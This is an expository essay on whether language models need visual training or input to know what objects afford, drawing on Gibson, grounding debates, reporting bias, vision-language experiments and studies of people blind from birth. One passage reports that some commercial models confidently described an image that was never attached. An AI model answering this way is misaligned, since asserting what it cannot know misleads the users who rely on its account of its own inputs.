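# Do language models need visual input to know what objects can be used for?

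## What is an affordance, and what could it mean to need sight for it?

An affordance is an action that an object makes possible for a given agent. A chair allows a person to sit, a mug allows a person to carry coffee, and a rope allows anyone with hands to tie things together. The American psychologist James J. Gibson derived the noun from the verb "to afford". He introduced it in the 1960s, according to *The History and Philosophy of Ecological Psychology*, and refined the concept during the 1970s. Designers, roboticists and AI researchers have since adopted it.

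Language models learn from enormous amounts of text and can answer questions about what a mug is for, though some of them have never processed a picture of one. Whether that matters depends on what an affordance is and which of several meanings of "needing sight" is intended.

### Gibson's concept

In *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his 1979 book *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception*, Gibson defined the affordances of an environment as what it offers an animal, for good or ill. His basic example is a surface, which affords support if it is nearly horizontal, nearly flat, large enough for the animal and rigid enough for the animal's weight. If it is also knee-high, it affords sitting. Its colour and texture don't affect either affordance.

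Gibson insisted that these properties be measured relative to the animal, not in a physicist's units. Knee-high for a child is lower than knee-high for an adult. A human hand can grasp a five-inch cube but not a ten-inch one. A kitchen chair meets all the conditions for an adult to sit on it, but it is too small for an elephant and far from rigid under an elephant's weight. Under Gibson's 1977 definition, quoted in *Rediscovering Affordance* (Liao, Todi and colleagues, 2021), what a thing affords likewise depends on the combination of its material and its surfaces, considered in relation to some animal.

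Some later writers also include the environment. *Towards a logic of affordances* (Gruszczyński, Menchón and colleagues, 2025) treats an affordance as a relation between an actor, an object and an environment, each with its own properties. For example, a person who can climb a ladder on a dry floor may be unable to climb it on wet ice.

An affordance does not depend on what anyone wants. Gibson's example is a postbox, which affords posting a letter even to a passer-by who has no letter to post. This matters for testing because a claim about an affordance is right or wrong regardless of what the person asking wants.

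Gibson also held that perceiving an affordance does not require naming the object. A stone can be a missile, a paperweight, a bookend, a hammer or the bob of a pendulum, and a person can see these uses whatever they call the stone. A language model, by contrast, starts with the word "stone" and has to infer from it that the object can be thrown or used as a hammer.

The idea that affordances require sight owes much of its appeal to another of Gibson's claims, that light reflected from surfaces carries enough information for an observer to perceive affordances directly, without reasoning. But Gibson did not limit affordances to sight. Touch, sound, smell and taste also carry information, and looks can mislead. People walk into closed glass doors and mistake poison ivy for ivy. A metal object that affords grasping will give an electric shock if it carries a current, and it may look the same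 either way. *Perceiving affordances and the problem of visually indiscernible kinds* (Hansen, 2024) discusses a bar of soap that nobody could distinguish from a lemon by sight alone.

Gibson wrote that everyone over the age of six knows what a postbox is for and where the nearest one is, even when it is out of sight. Hansen objects that this is too intellectual to count as perception, and that people infer it. Hansen is probably right about perception, which makes the example useful for thinking about language models, because it separates perceiving an affordance from knowing about one. A model with no camera cannot perceive that a postbox takes letters, but it might still know that it does.

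Not everybody uses the word as Gibson did. Liao and colleagues describe how Donald Norman, writing for designers, treated affordances as clues to how a thing works, while William Gaver separated what a thing allows from the information that reveals it. For Gaver, an affordance can be hidden, and an apparent one can be false. His distinction suits model testing best, because whether a mug can hold liquid doesn't depend on who is looking at it.

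### What the models learn from

Knowledge of affordances is part of physical commonsense, the everyday knowledge of how objects and materials behave and what people can do with them. Physical commonsense includes knowing that ceramic breaks when dropped on a stone floor and that water runs out through a crack.

A text-only model is a language model trained on text and never on images, sound or action. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes how the training works. The program splits text into words and pieces of words, represents each piece as a long list of numbers called a vector, and estimates which piece comes next. It then adjusts its internal settings to make the piece that actually came next more probable. After many rounds, words that occur in similar contexts have similar vectors.

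*A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kennington, 2026) gives a toy version that needs only counting. In ordinary text, "apricot" and "pineapple" both appear near "boil", "sugar" and "water", while "digital" and "information" appear near "data" and "function". The counts alone are enough to group the two fruits together. By the same process, a program with no access to a real mug should place "mug" close to "cup", because people write both words near "coffee" and "drink".

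A vision-language model learns from images together with text and can take both as input. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe one common method, in which developers give the model pairs of images and captions and train it to predict whether each pair belongs together. After training, the model represents a photograph of a mug and its caption, "a chipped blue mug", as nearby vectors in a shared space.

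Images might add grounding, a link between words and the things they refer to, made through perception or action. Kennington's example is the word "chair". People know chairs mostly from seeing them, from the muscle memory of fitting into them, and from the relief of sitting down after a long time standing, and only a little from reading.

Researchers use the term "grounding" in several ways. Chandu, Bisk and Black (2021), in *Grounding 'Grounding' in NLP*, point out that language-technology researchers use it for any linking of text to data or to something other than text, whereas cognitive scientists use it for establishing the shared information that two speakers need to communicate. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five senses, two of which matter here. Sensorimotor grounding ties a word to representations of seeing and handling the thing. Referential grounding ties the word to the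 thing itself. The symbol grounding argument is about this second sense, and holds that words explained only by other words are never connected to the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding, so a text-only model might have it and a vision-language model might lack it.

Even if they are right, it doesn't follow that a text-only model knows much about mugs. Its word "mug" could refer to mugs while the model was wrong about most of what mugs can be used for, so reference and knowledge of affordances need separate evidence.

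### A mug, a cracked mug and a mug on a sign

Mugs hold liquid. That is a general affordance, meaning what objects of a kind usually allow, and it survives plenty of exceptions.

A particular affordance is what one object allows in its present state. A mug with a crack through its base can't keep coffee in, although it can still hold pencils. On Hansen's account, an object affords an action if it is not impossible for a particular subject to do it at a particular time and under particular conditions. The crack changed what this mug affords, but the generalization "mugs hold liquid" is still true.

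The third mug is a picture, painted on a sign above a café door. People will call it "the mug on the sign", but nobody can pour anything into it. The sign is a board and has the affordances of a board. *TEXT2AFFORD* (Adak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point by noting that a person can roll an apple but not an apple logo.

The information needed differs from case to case. Someone may well have written that mugs hold liquid. But no one will have written about a crack that appeared in a particular mug this morning unless its owner mentions it, so a model has to learn about it from a sentence or a picture. For the painted mug, the words "on the sign" are enough for a careful reader to work out that it can't hold liquid.

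### Three questions that are easy to confuse

"Do language models need visual input?" can be a question about training. Could a model trained only on text know what objects can be used for, or must it also have been trained on images?

The question can also be about what input the model has when somebody asks about an object. However experienced a potter is, they cannot tell whether a mug in the next room is cracked unless they look at it or hear from someone who has. A model asked about a mug that nobody has described to it is in the same position, so if it fails, that is not evidence that its training lacked pictures.

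The third possibility is that the model must reach its answer the way people do. Someone might accept that a text-only model gives the right answers about mugs but deny that it understands them, because they think understanding has to come from the senses. Philosophers disagree about whether thought in general requires senses. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, ascribes meaningful thoughts to "pure thinkers", imagined beings that have never had any senses. Others hold that such a being could not think at all.

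The process question is also difficult because researchers disagree about how people detect affordances. Gibson thought that people perceive them directly. Liao and colleagues contrast this with a recognition view, on which people see that stairs are climbable by classifying them, a skill learned from labelled examples. They propose a third account, in which people learn by trying actions and registering success or failure. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AFFORDANCE20Q*, define affordance reasoning as inference from physical properties such as shape and material, and credit the idea to Gibson. Yet Gibson wrote in 1979 that people looking at objects perceive affordances and ordinarily do not notice the separate qualities. A model that inferred "cuts" from "rigid" and "sharp-edged" would therefore meet Jiang and colleagues' definition without doing what Gibson thought people do.

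### Four combinations of training and testing

The questions about training and input can vary independently, which gives four set-ups.

| Trained on | Tested with | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Text | A text-only model reads: "A mug has a crack right through its base. Will it hold coffee?" |
| Text | Text and an image | A separate program turns a photograph of the cracked mug into a caption, and the text-only model answers from the caption |
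| Text and images | Text | A vision-language model gets the written question about the crack and no picture |
| Text and images | Text and an image | A vision-language model gets the photograph and the question "Will this hold coffee?" |

A text-only model cannot take in a photograph, so in the caption set-up something else has to describe it, and the model receives none of the details the caption omits. Engineers can instead attach an image-processing component to an already trained language model, but once they train the combination on pictures, it is no longer clearly a text-only system.

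A text-only test is one whose questions and answers are all in words, whatever the model learned from. Many models that take these tests are not text-only models. Jiang and colleagues, for instance, gave the same text-only test to Llama 3.1 8B, which learned from text, and to GPT-5, which can also take images. A poor score for GPT-5 on such a test would not show how a model that has never had pictures would perform.

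To isolate the effect of training on images, researchers have to keep the test in words and change the model. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, comparing 30 text-only and vision-language models. But any two models are likely to differ in size, training text and later tuning as well. A matched comparison therefore uses two models that differ, as nearly as possible, only in whether they trained on images. To isolate the effect of visual input, researchers test the same model with and without a picture. Comparing a text-only model without a picture to a vision-language model with one changes both training and input, so a gap between them could come from either.

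### What would count as evidence

For general affordances, the strongest evidence that training needs images would come from comparing a vision-language model with a matched text-only model on written questions. The vision-language model would have to do better, mainly on affordances that depend on shape, size or other visible features, and the gap would have to persist as the text-only model was trained on more text. An equal gain on all kinds of question would suggest that the vision-language model was simply better overall. The evidence against needing images would be a text-only model that did equally well, even on objects and uses that people seldom write about. These cases matter because of reporting bias, the gap between how often things are true and how often people write them down.

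Familiar objects make a weaker test than unfamiliar ones. A model asked what a knife is for can answer "cutting" from a learned link between the name and the use, without using any information about the blade. That answer shows that text can supply the fact that knives cut, but it is poor evidence that the model could work out what else might cut when no knife is available.

The test for the cracked mug is to ask the same model about it with and without a photograph. If the text doesn't reveal the mug's condition and the model answers correctly only with the photograph, it needed something from the photograph. Replacing the photograph with a written description of the crack would help to show whether the model needed *sight*. If it does as well with the description, it needed the information but not the image. If it does worse even with a full and accurate description, the case for visual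 input is much stronger. A photograph of an intact mug is a good control, since a model that gives the same answer to both photographs isn't using them. The test doesn't work if the photograph doesn't show the side of the mug with the crack.

If a model is told in words that a mug is painted on a sign and still answers that a person could drink from it, it has made a mistake about language or about pictures in general. A lack of visual detail didn't cause the mistake. If the model instead gets a photograph and has to work out whether the mug is real or painted, sight does affect the answer, though a close-up that crops out the edge of the sign could fool a person too.

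Scores alone cannot show how a model reaches its answers. Researchers could get some evidence by checking whether the answers follow an object's properties when its name is missing or misleading, and whether the model's mistakes resemble people's. A perfect score would be enough for someone who only wants correct answers to practical questions, such as whether a mug will leak, but it need not persuade someone who believes that real understanding must come through the senses.

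## Why might text leave out what affordances depend on?

People who doubt that a model can learn affordances from text usually make one of three arguments. First, words explained only by other words may never connect to anything in the world. Second, people may not bother to write down what anyone can see. Third, one description may fit several objects that have different uses. These arguments are distinct, so a good reply to one may not answer the others.

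### Words explained only by other words

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad set out the symbol grounding problem in 1990. Coelho Mollo and Millière retell his best-known illustration, in which someone tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese-only dictionary, where each entry leads only to more entries. This would be extremely hard for someone who already speaks another language, though codebreakers manage something similar with dead languages. Harnad thought it would be impossible for someone with no first language.

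Harnad's solution was to connect a basic stock of words to perception and define other words in terms of those, so not every word would need its own experience. Someone who can recognize horses and stripes could pick out a zebra at first sight after hearing that it looks like a horse with stripes.

Harnad raised the symbol grounding problem for symbolic AI, meaning programs that manipulate explicit symbols by rules. He expected neural networks to be part of the solution, but he wanted them to learn from sensory input. A text-only language model is a neural network that gets no sensory input, so it still faces the problem.

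Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied the argument to language models. They use "form" for anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, and define meaning as a relation between form and something outside language. They formalize this relation as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is an intent that a speaker can use *e* to convey. Understanding an expression means getting from *e* to *i*. A text-only model's training data contain no intents, however many expressions they include, so in their view the model cannot learn how to pair the two.

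Bender and Koller illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is good at statistics, and it eventually learns to predict how one castaway will reply to the other. Then it cuts the cable and sends the replies itself. It handles small talk well, and when the remaining castaway describes a coconut catapult she has invented, vague praise is a good enough reply. But then a bear chases her, and she asks how to make a weapon from a couple of sticks. Bender and Koller think the octopus must fail here, since it cannot connect the word "stick" to any stick. They typed a similar plea into GPT-2, a text-only model from 2019, and got the reply "You're not going to get away with this!"

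The castaway's question is about affordances. The story claims that the octopus could not pick out a stick from a row of objects, which seems right. It also claims that the octopus's answers would eventually go wrong, but this doesn't follow from the first claim. The castaway can see her own sticks. She needs a sentence like "sharpen the longer one and keep the point towards the bear", and she can connect the words to the sticks herself. A library might contain the information needed to write that sentence, even if the two islanders' chat never did.

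Bender and Koller reply that the amount of text doesn't matter, because people keep having new things to say and the octopus would have to memorize infinitely many responses. But a system that generalizes doesn't need to memorize them all, and the octopus already generalizes a little when it treats coconuts like mangos. How far that can go with unusual objects is an empirical question. GPT-2's reply is evidence only about GPT-2, but the psychologists Arthur Glenberg and David Robertson had already tested an earlier text-based method on this question.

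Bender and Koller concede a point that also helps the other side. They imagine a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, without ever seeing a program run. Some of that code consists of tests that pair an input with the expected output, and they accept that a learner able to recognize these tests would have partial grounding. Ordinary writing sometimes pairs an action with its result in a similar way, as in "I stood on the crate and it gave way". The pairing is still in words, so it wouldn't satisfy Harnad, but it is the kind of information that someone asking about crates wants.

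The grounding argument does not require sight in particular, since handling a stick would connect the word "stick" to the world at least as well as seeing one. Pictures alone would not be enough either. In another thought experiment, Bender and Koller imagine a model trained on English text and a huge number of unlabelled photographs, with nothing to show which words go with which pictures. Without that link, they expect the model to fail when asked how many dogs in a photograph are jumping.

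### What people don't bother to write down

Even if grounding is not a problem, text might still be a poor sample of the facts. Gordon and Van Durme (2013) give many examples in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*. They used Knext, a program that extracts general claims from text, and found 934,721 mentions implying that people have eyes but only 1,568 implying that they have a spleen. In about a trillion words of web text, "murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" about 725,000 times. People were described as late about fifteen times as often as on time.

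Text leaves out some facts about objects partly because, as the philosopher Paul Grice observed, speakers give as much information as the listener needs and leave out what the listener can fill in. People write "a blue pencil" but rarely "a yellow pencil", because they expect pencils to be yellow. They also write about what interests them, so they are more likely to write about murder than about breathing.

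The concern for affordances is that people hardly ever state some of the facts they need in order to understand language. Gordon and Van Durme's list of such facts includes that nobody can grab something out of reach, that people can't walk through walls, and that solid objects tend to keep their shape. Children learn these things by handling objects, or perhaps are born knowing them, and adults have no reason to mention them. Unusual facts also go unmentioned if they are trivial, like a scratch on someone's arm. A hairline crack in a mug might be left out for the same reason, even though it can make the mug leak.

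Reporting bias distorts how often things seem to happen more than whether they seem possible. Even the spleen, which people seldom write about, appeared 47,000 times in the web text, enough to learn that people have one. A model needs only a modest number of mentions to learn that mugs can hold liquid. It is much harder to learn from text how often mugs leak, because people have little reason to mention a mug that doesn't.

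Gordon and Van Durme also show that text can imply facts it doesn't state. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that a person has two legs. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" is only worth writing if dropped glasses often break, and the word "but" signals that expectation. "The tree had no branches" suggests that trees usually have them. They don't think this fixes the problem, since even phrases that merely identify a plane mention crashing more often than landing. But they were writing about programs that extract and count claims. A language model has to predict what comes after "I dropped the glass, but", so its training rewards it for learning the expectation as well as the statement.

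Training on images may not remove reporting bias, because vision-language models learn largely from captions, and people tend to leave the same things out of captions as out of other text. Someone captioning a photograph of a mug on a table has little reason to add that the mug is the right way up. The image shows this, but the caption doesn't help the model connect it to words. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) investigates reporting bias in this kind of data, including whether annotators need explicit instructions to mention what they would otherwise omit.

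### One description, many chairs

The remaining argument concerns the object someone is asking about, and it can be stated precisely. It would hold even if a model's words were perfectly grounded and people wrote down every kind of fact in proportion to how common it is.

Let *p* be the probability that an affordance holds, given everything in the text. A reader who answers "yes" is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, and one who answers "no" is wrong with probability *p*. The reader does best by giving the more likely answer, which is wrong with probability min(*p*, 1 − *p*). Choosing at random doesn't help, because a reader who answers "yes" with probability *q* has an error rate of *q*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *q*)*p*, a weighted average of the two rates that can't be below the smaller one. Over many texts, each with its own *p*, no reader can have an error rate below the average of min(*p*, 1 − *p*),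 which statisticians call the Bayes error.

In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 chairs have a broken leg, and a person can sit on any chair except those 50. The reader is told only that the chair is "the chair in the hall", and being in a hall makes a break neither more nor less likely. So *p* is 0.95, and the best answer is always "yes", which is wrong for the 50 broken chairs, an error rate of 5%. An experienced carpenter given only those words could do no better, and neither could a model, however many photographs it was trained on.

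If photographs show 80% of breaks and never make a sound chair look broken, a reader who sees them can identify 40 of the 50 broken chairs. The reader answers "no" for those 40 and "yes" for the other 960, of which 10 have breaks that the photographs don't show. The minimum error rate falls to 10 in 1,000, or 1%.

A sentence can do the same. If somebody writes "one leg is broken" for exactly those 40 chairs and nothing for the rest, the reader sorts the chairs into the same two groups and again gets 10 wrong. The limit therefore comes from what the description includes, not from text as a medium. Photographs have a limit too, since they don't show the hidden breaks in those ten chairs.

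The error floor mostly affects particular affordances. Answering "Can people sit on chairs?" doesn't require seeing the hall. The floor also assumes a reader who knows the true value of *p*, and reporting bias can raise the error by distorting the reader's estimate. A model that has read mainly about collapsing chairs, and takes *p* to be below one half, would answer "no" every time and be wrong about 95% of the chairs. More training could correct that estimate and reduce the error to 5%, but no further.

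In practice, a chair's broken leg appears in text only if someone notices it and mentions it. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, point out that one caption can fit many visibly different images, and that text captures spatial and textural detail only to a limited extent. They add that writing out an image's pixel values as text would lose no information but would lose the structure that makes the image useful. A writer can report a broken leg in four words, but might need a page of measurements to show whether a hand would fit through the gaps in an oddly carved chair back, and few people would write that page.

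### Text by people who can see

The most common reply is that text already contains a good deal of perceptual information, because the people who wrote it could see. Text can reflect that orange looks more like red than like blue even if nobody writes it down. If people use "orange" and "red" to describe similar things, such as sunsets and autumn leaves, the two words will appear near many of the same words.

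*Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021) compared text-only models' representations of English colour terms with the positions of matching colour chips in CIELAB, a colour space built so that distances match how different two colours look to people. The two arrangements partly agreed, more so in larger models, though even simple models picked up some of the pattern. People born blind are a natural comparison because they also learn about colour from what others say.

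This result answers the argument from reporting bias, at least for colour. It is weaker against the grounding argument, because a model could arrange its colour terms correctly and still be unable to tell which one applies to a tomato in front of a camera. In the experiment, the researchers knew which chip went with which term. The result does not address the error floor, because patterns in other people's writing can't reveal the state of the chair in the hall.

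Later work suggested that the missing link could be simple. Koepke and colleagues credit Merullo and colleagues with showing that a learned linear transformation can map between an image model and a language model while both are frozen, meaning that training doesn't change their internal settings. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) describes this line of work as producing combined systems that could caption images and answer questions about them without further training on images and text. It is hard to see how such a simple connection could have been enough if the language model had no usable visual structure. But the connection had to be learned from examples, so Harnad could fairly say that this learning was the grounding.

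### Which text prepares a model to see?

In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) asked where this visual structure comes from. They use "visual priors" to mean what a language model learns from text that later helps it with images. For instance, text-only models can write code that draws objects and scenes. Other researchers had used such drawings to pre-train image models that then worked on real photographs.

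Han and colleagues trained language models from scratch on text they controlled, then used the same procedure to teach each one to use images. The models had between 340 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Most experiments used models with 3 billion parameters, trained on 30 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The researchers kept an existing image-processing network fixed and trained a small connector between it and the language model on a million captioned images. They then tuned the system on 3.5 million instructions, about 2 million of which included images, and used 16 benchmarks to measure how well it answered questions about pictures. Because the visual training stayed the same, differences between the models' scores should reflect the text. The study included more than 100 experiments and used 500,000 hours of processor time.

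Scores generally rose with model size and the amount of text, but the kind of text mattered too. In one experiment, each of 16 models learned from a single source, such as law, food or computer code. Han and colleagues class some benchmarks as vision-centric, including tests of counting and judging spatial layout. The best scores on these came from models trained on text full of reasoning, such as code, mathematics and academic writing, or text full of visual description, such as writing about art and food. When the researchers varied the proportions, adding reasoning text kept helping until it made up about 75% of the total, while adding visual description helped only at first. The best mixture had about 60% reasoning and 15% visual description, and scored 32.7% on average. The worst in that search scored 30.7%, so the choice of mixture made a modest difference.

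They concluded that visual priors have at least two parts, perception and reasoning. Across 105 models, scores on general questions about pictures correlated with scores on reading text and charts (0.37), and scores on knowledge questions correlated with vision-centric scores (0.33). Correlations between the two pairs were close to zero or slightly negative. More reasoning text improved reasoning-heavy scores with all three image-processing networks they tried, while perception scores followed no common pattern. Perception also depended more on the later training with images. Removing the perception examples from that stage lowered scores most on general questions and on reading text and charts.

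Correlations of 0.37 and 0.33 only weakly support a two-part division, which Han and colleagues call a simplification. Their largest experiment also fits it poorly. They trained two models with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each, one on a mixture chosen for language tasks and the other on a "balanced" mixture with more reasoning text. They then gave both models a larger version of the visual training. The last column of the table adds "blind" tuning, in which the model is first trained on questions about pictures without the pictures.

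| Questions about pictures | Language mixture (%) | Balanced mixture (%) | Balanced mixture with blind tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 46.92 | 49.59 | 50.90 |
| Knowledge | 28.35 | 29.02 | 31.25 |
| Reading text and charts | 21.49 | 23.63 | 22.60 |
| Vision-centric | 46.31 | 46.59 | 47.32 |
| Overall | 37.32 | 38.64 | 39.56 |

The balanced mixture raised the overall score by 1.32 points. General questions gained 2.67 points and reading questions 2.14, while knowledge and vision-centric questions gained only 0.67 and 0.28. Those last two should have gained the most if reasoning text mainly builds visual reasoning. The balanced mixture even contained less general web text, the source that had improved perception most in the smaller experiments. The balanced model was also better at predicting text, so it may simply have been better overall. Han and colleagues used one random seed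 throughout, which makes differences of a fraction of a point hard to interpret.

Blind tuning, in which the model practised without pictures, raised the overall benchmark score by nearly another point. Knowledge questions gained the most, while the score for reading text and charts fell. A model can often guess the answer to a science question without seeing the picture, whereas it has to see a chart to read it. Some of what looks like visual ability in these scores must therefore be ordinary knowledge and good guessing.

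Han and colleagues also asked finished commercial models about images that were not attached. When asked which of four things was visible in one such image, GPT-5 answered "a person's arm", Gemini 2.5 Pro chose a striped wall, and Claude Sonnet 4 answered that there was no image. The first two gave a firm answer when the input did not settle the question, whereas a sensible reader of "the chair in the hall" would answer "probably" or ask about the legs.

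The experiments are the best support so far for the reply to reporting bias, because they show that the choice of text changes how well a model later handles images. They are weaker evidence about grounding, since every model had trained on images before it was tested. None of the benchmarks was about affordances. Han and colleagues also did not test whether training on images improves a model's answers to purely written questions.

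### Do text and image models end up alike?

A bolder version of the reply is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to this hypothesis, networks trained on different kinds of data, such as text and images, converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable. If so, it might hardly matter whether a model learns from text or pictures.

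The main evidence came from 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, the researchers found the ten others that an image model represents as most similar. They then found the ten captions that a language model represents as most similar to that picture's caption, and counted how many belonged to the same ten pictures. The overlap was well above chance and higher for stronger language models.

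Koepke and colleagues repeated the test with far more pictures to choose from. The overlap between one image model and one language model fell from 13.5% with 1,024 pictures to 0.8% with 15 million. Pairs of image models, or pairs of language models, still overlapped by 35% to 62% on large collections. In a small collection, the two kinds of model agree partly because there are no closer matches to choose. Given a photograph of a car and millions of alternatives, an image model may find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car in any pose. When Koepke and colleagues let the number of neighbours grow with the collection, the agreement stayed stable, so the models do share broad categories. Longer captions helped only up to somewhere between 100 and 250 words, which suggests that missing detail in the captions was only part of the problem.

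Koepke and colleagues also found that the newest language models no longer followed the upward trend. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) recovered the trend by using cleaner, more informative captions. Across 21 language models, agreement with an image model then correlated at 0.66 with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The overlap passed 30%, which is more than in some models trained to match pictures with captions, but well short of the roughly 50% between models of the same kind. Because Herbst and colleagues used 1,024 pairs and ten neighbours, their result supports agreement on broad categories but does not overturn Koepke and colleagues' finding about fine detail.

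Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, changed what models do instead of comparing what they store. For any word, they computed the direction inside a language model that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. Using one set of words, they fitted a rotation that maps these directions into another model, then tested it on other words. When they took a text-only model's direction from "dog" to "elephant" and added it to a vision-language model as it processed a photograph of a dog, the second model answered "elephant". When the image showed two dogs side by side and they applied the change to one half, the answer changed for that half alone in 92% of tests.

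The vision-language model had learned from captions, so Murphy and Brostow repeated the experiment with 19 image classifiers that had never processed text. The transfer worked both ways between every classifier and each of 23 language models, but it was only partial. A direction from a language model moved a classifier 23% as far as the classifier's own direction did, and about two-thirds of that effect was shared with closely related categories. The classifiers were also not entirely independent of language, because they had learned to distinguish 1,000 named categories chosen by people.

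This research weakens the grounding argument. Bender and Koller expected a model given text and unlabelled photographs to be unable to connect them. But if words and pictures fall into similar patterns, someone could in principle match them without labels. Koepke and colleagues cite work that has done this on small sets of categories, but add that such results haven't scaled to realistic collections of images. Murphy and Brostow needed nearly 600 known class names to fit the rotation for their classifiers.

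Convergence on broad categories may be enough for a model to learn what mugs in general are good for. It is less likely to be enough when two mugs differ in a way that affects their use, such as one being upright and the other upturned. Even perfect convergence would not lower the error floor, because a model with an ideal representation of chairs would still need a sentence or a picture to learn that a particular chair has a broken leg.

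## What do people blind from birth know about objects they have never seen?

A text-only model has no sight, touch, hearing or body, so when it is wrong about what an object can be used for, it is hard to tell which of these it needed. People born blind lack only sight, so anything they know about objects is something a human can learn without seeing.

### What a rhino looks like

Animals make a useful test because few people, blind or sighted, have handled species such as the rhino. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, questioned 20 adults born blind and 20 sighted adults of similar age and education. Participants got only the animals' names, on Braille or printed cards or read aloud. Another 35 sighted people did some of the tasks online, and the researchers used their answers as a standard for comparing the two groups.

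In one task, blind and sighted participants put 13 animals in order of size. The average order was nearly the same in both groups, and 15 of the 20 blind participants ranked elephants above rhinos, as did 19 of the 20 sighted participants. But individual blind participants gave only 50% of the animals the same rank as the online group did, on average, compared with 81% for sighted participants. When they ordered 15 animals by height, the figures were 30% and 62%. Both groups put elephants and rhinos above bears and cows, but only the sighted participants consistently put bears above cows.

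Participants also sorted 30 animals into piles by shape, then by skin texture, then by colour. The table's first three columns of figures are based on correlations, and higher figures mean closer agreement. The last column uses the labels that sighted participants gave their piles, and shows the chance that two words picked at random from everything they said about an animal are the same. A high figure therefore means people find the feature easy to put into words.

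| Sorted by | Blind group with sighted group | Blind individuals with sighted group | Sighted individuals with sighted group | Ease of description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

The difference between blind and sighted participants was not statistically significant for shape but was large for colour. When they sorted animals by colour, sighted participants put polar bears with sheep and swans, and pigs with flamingos, while the blind participants' piles showed no such pattern.

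Colour was also the easiest feature to describe, so if blind people relied on remembering what sighted people tell them, we would expect them to know colour best. Kim and colleagues proposed instead that blind people infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that a robin is a bird can infer that it has feathers and wings without ever hearing a robin described.

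The mistakes fit this proposal well. Half of the blind participants said that hippos have fur, and 30% said that elephants do, a sensible guess about a mammal. When asked which of a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich had the most different shape, 65% of sighted participants chose the parrot, but 63% of blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Reasoning from the kind of animal sometimes helped. Most blind participants said that sharks have scales, while most sighted participants said that they have skin. Sharks do have scales, but the scales are too fine to see easily.

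Another explanation goes back to the philosopher John Locke, who argued that a blind person could learn the shape of a statue from a description, having felt other shapes, but could not learn its colour this way. Kim and colleagues could not rule out this explanation. If Locke was right, the blind participants did well on shape because they had already learned by touch what the shape words meant, an advantage a text-only model would not have.

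### Did they need inference, or only word statistics?

Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan (2019), in *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge*, objected that language might supply this knowledge more directly. They used simple programs that learn by predicting which words appear near other words and have nothing built in for making inferences. They measured how close the programs placed the animals' names to one another, and to words such as "feathers" and "skin". The results correlated with people's judgements of shape, texture and colour, though the programs captured shape much better than colour. The programs also chose the right skin covering more often than chance.

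The programs also did better on shape than on colour, even though they had never touched anything. Touch may still explain the blind participants' results, as Locke's explanation suggests, but a learner can show the same pattern without it.

Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) replied in *Inference is key to learning appearance from language*. They agreed that language is probably a key source of knowledge about appearance but disputed how people learn from it. On every feature, blind and sighted people's answers were closer to each other than to the programs' answers, and the programs made errors that no person made, such as assigning feathers to goldfish. Kim and colleagues thought that the programs did best on shape because an animal's shape follows from its biological group, which text conveys well. Lewis and colleagues had already asked how blind people learn those groups, and had shown that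 word statistics contain them too.

In a second letter, *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) disputed the argument from colour. They searched 750 million words of film and television subtitles and found that, for 23 of the 30 animals, the colour people mentioned most often was not the typical one. For example, "white elephant" was more common than "gray elephant". This is reporting bias again. A colour can be easy to describe even if people don't often describe it correctly. The errors blind people made about colour are therefore what we would expect if they relied on descriptions.

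Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) replied in *Language, but not co-occurrence statistics, is useful for learning animal appearance* that blind participants still named an animal's typical colour more often than an untypical one. People who hear about the Pink Panther or a black sheep understand that the speaker is mentioning a cartoon or an exception, so they don't conclude that panthers are pink or that sheep are black.

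Ostarek and colleagues were right that how easily something can be described doesn't reliably indicate what blind people hear about it, so the colour result alone doesn't show that blind people rely on inference. But the participants' belief that hippos have fur is harder to explain by description, since probably nobody told them so. Blind people probably both learn from descriptions and make inferences. Both sides accept that much of the information is in language, so for language models the disagreement matters mainly to someone who wants a model to reach its answers as people do.

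### Working out a look from a use

People can also infer what a man-made object looks like from its purpose. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) asked 19 adults born blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours objects were likely to have. They paired 60 objects of similar shape. In each pair, having many colours would help one object do its job but be irrelevant or distracting for the other, as with a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit candies and painkillers.

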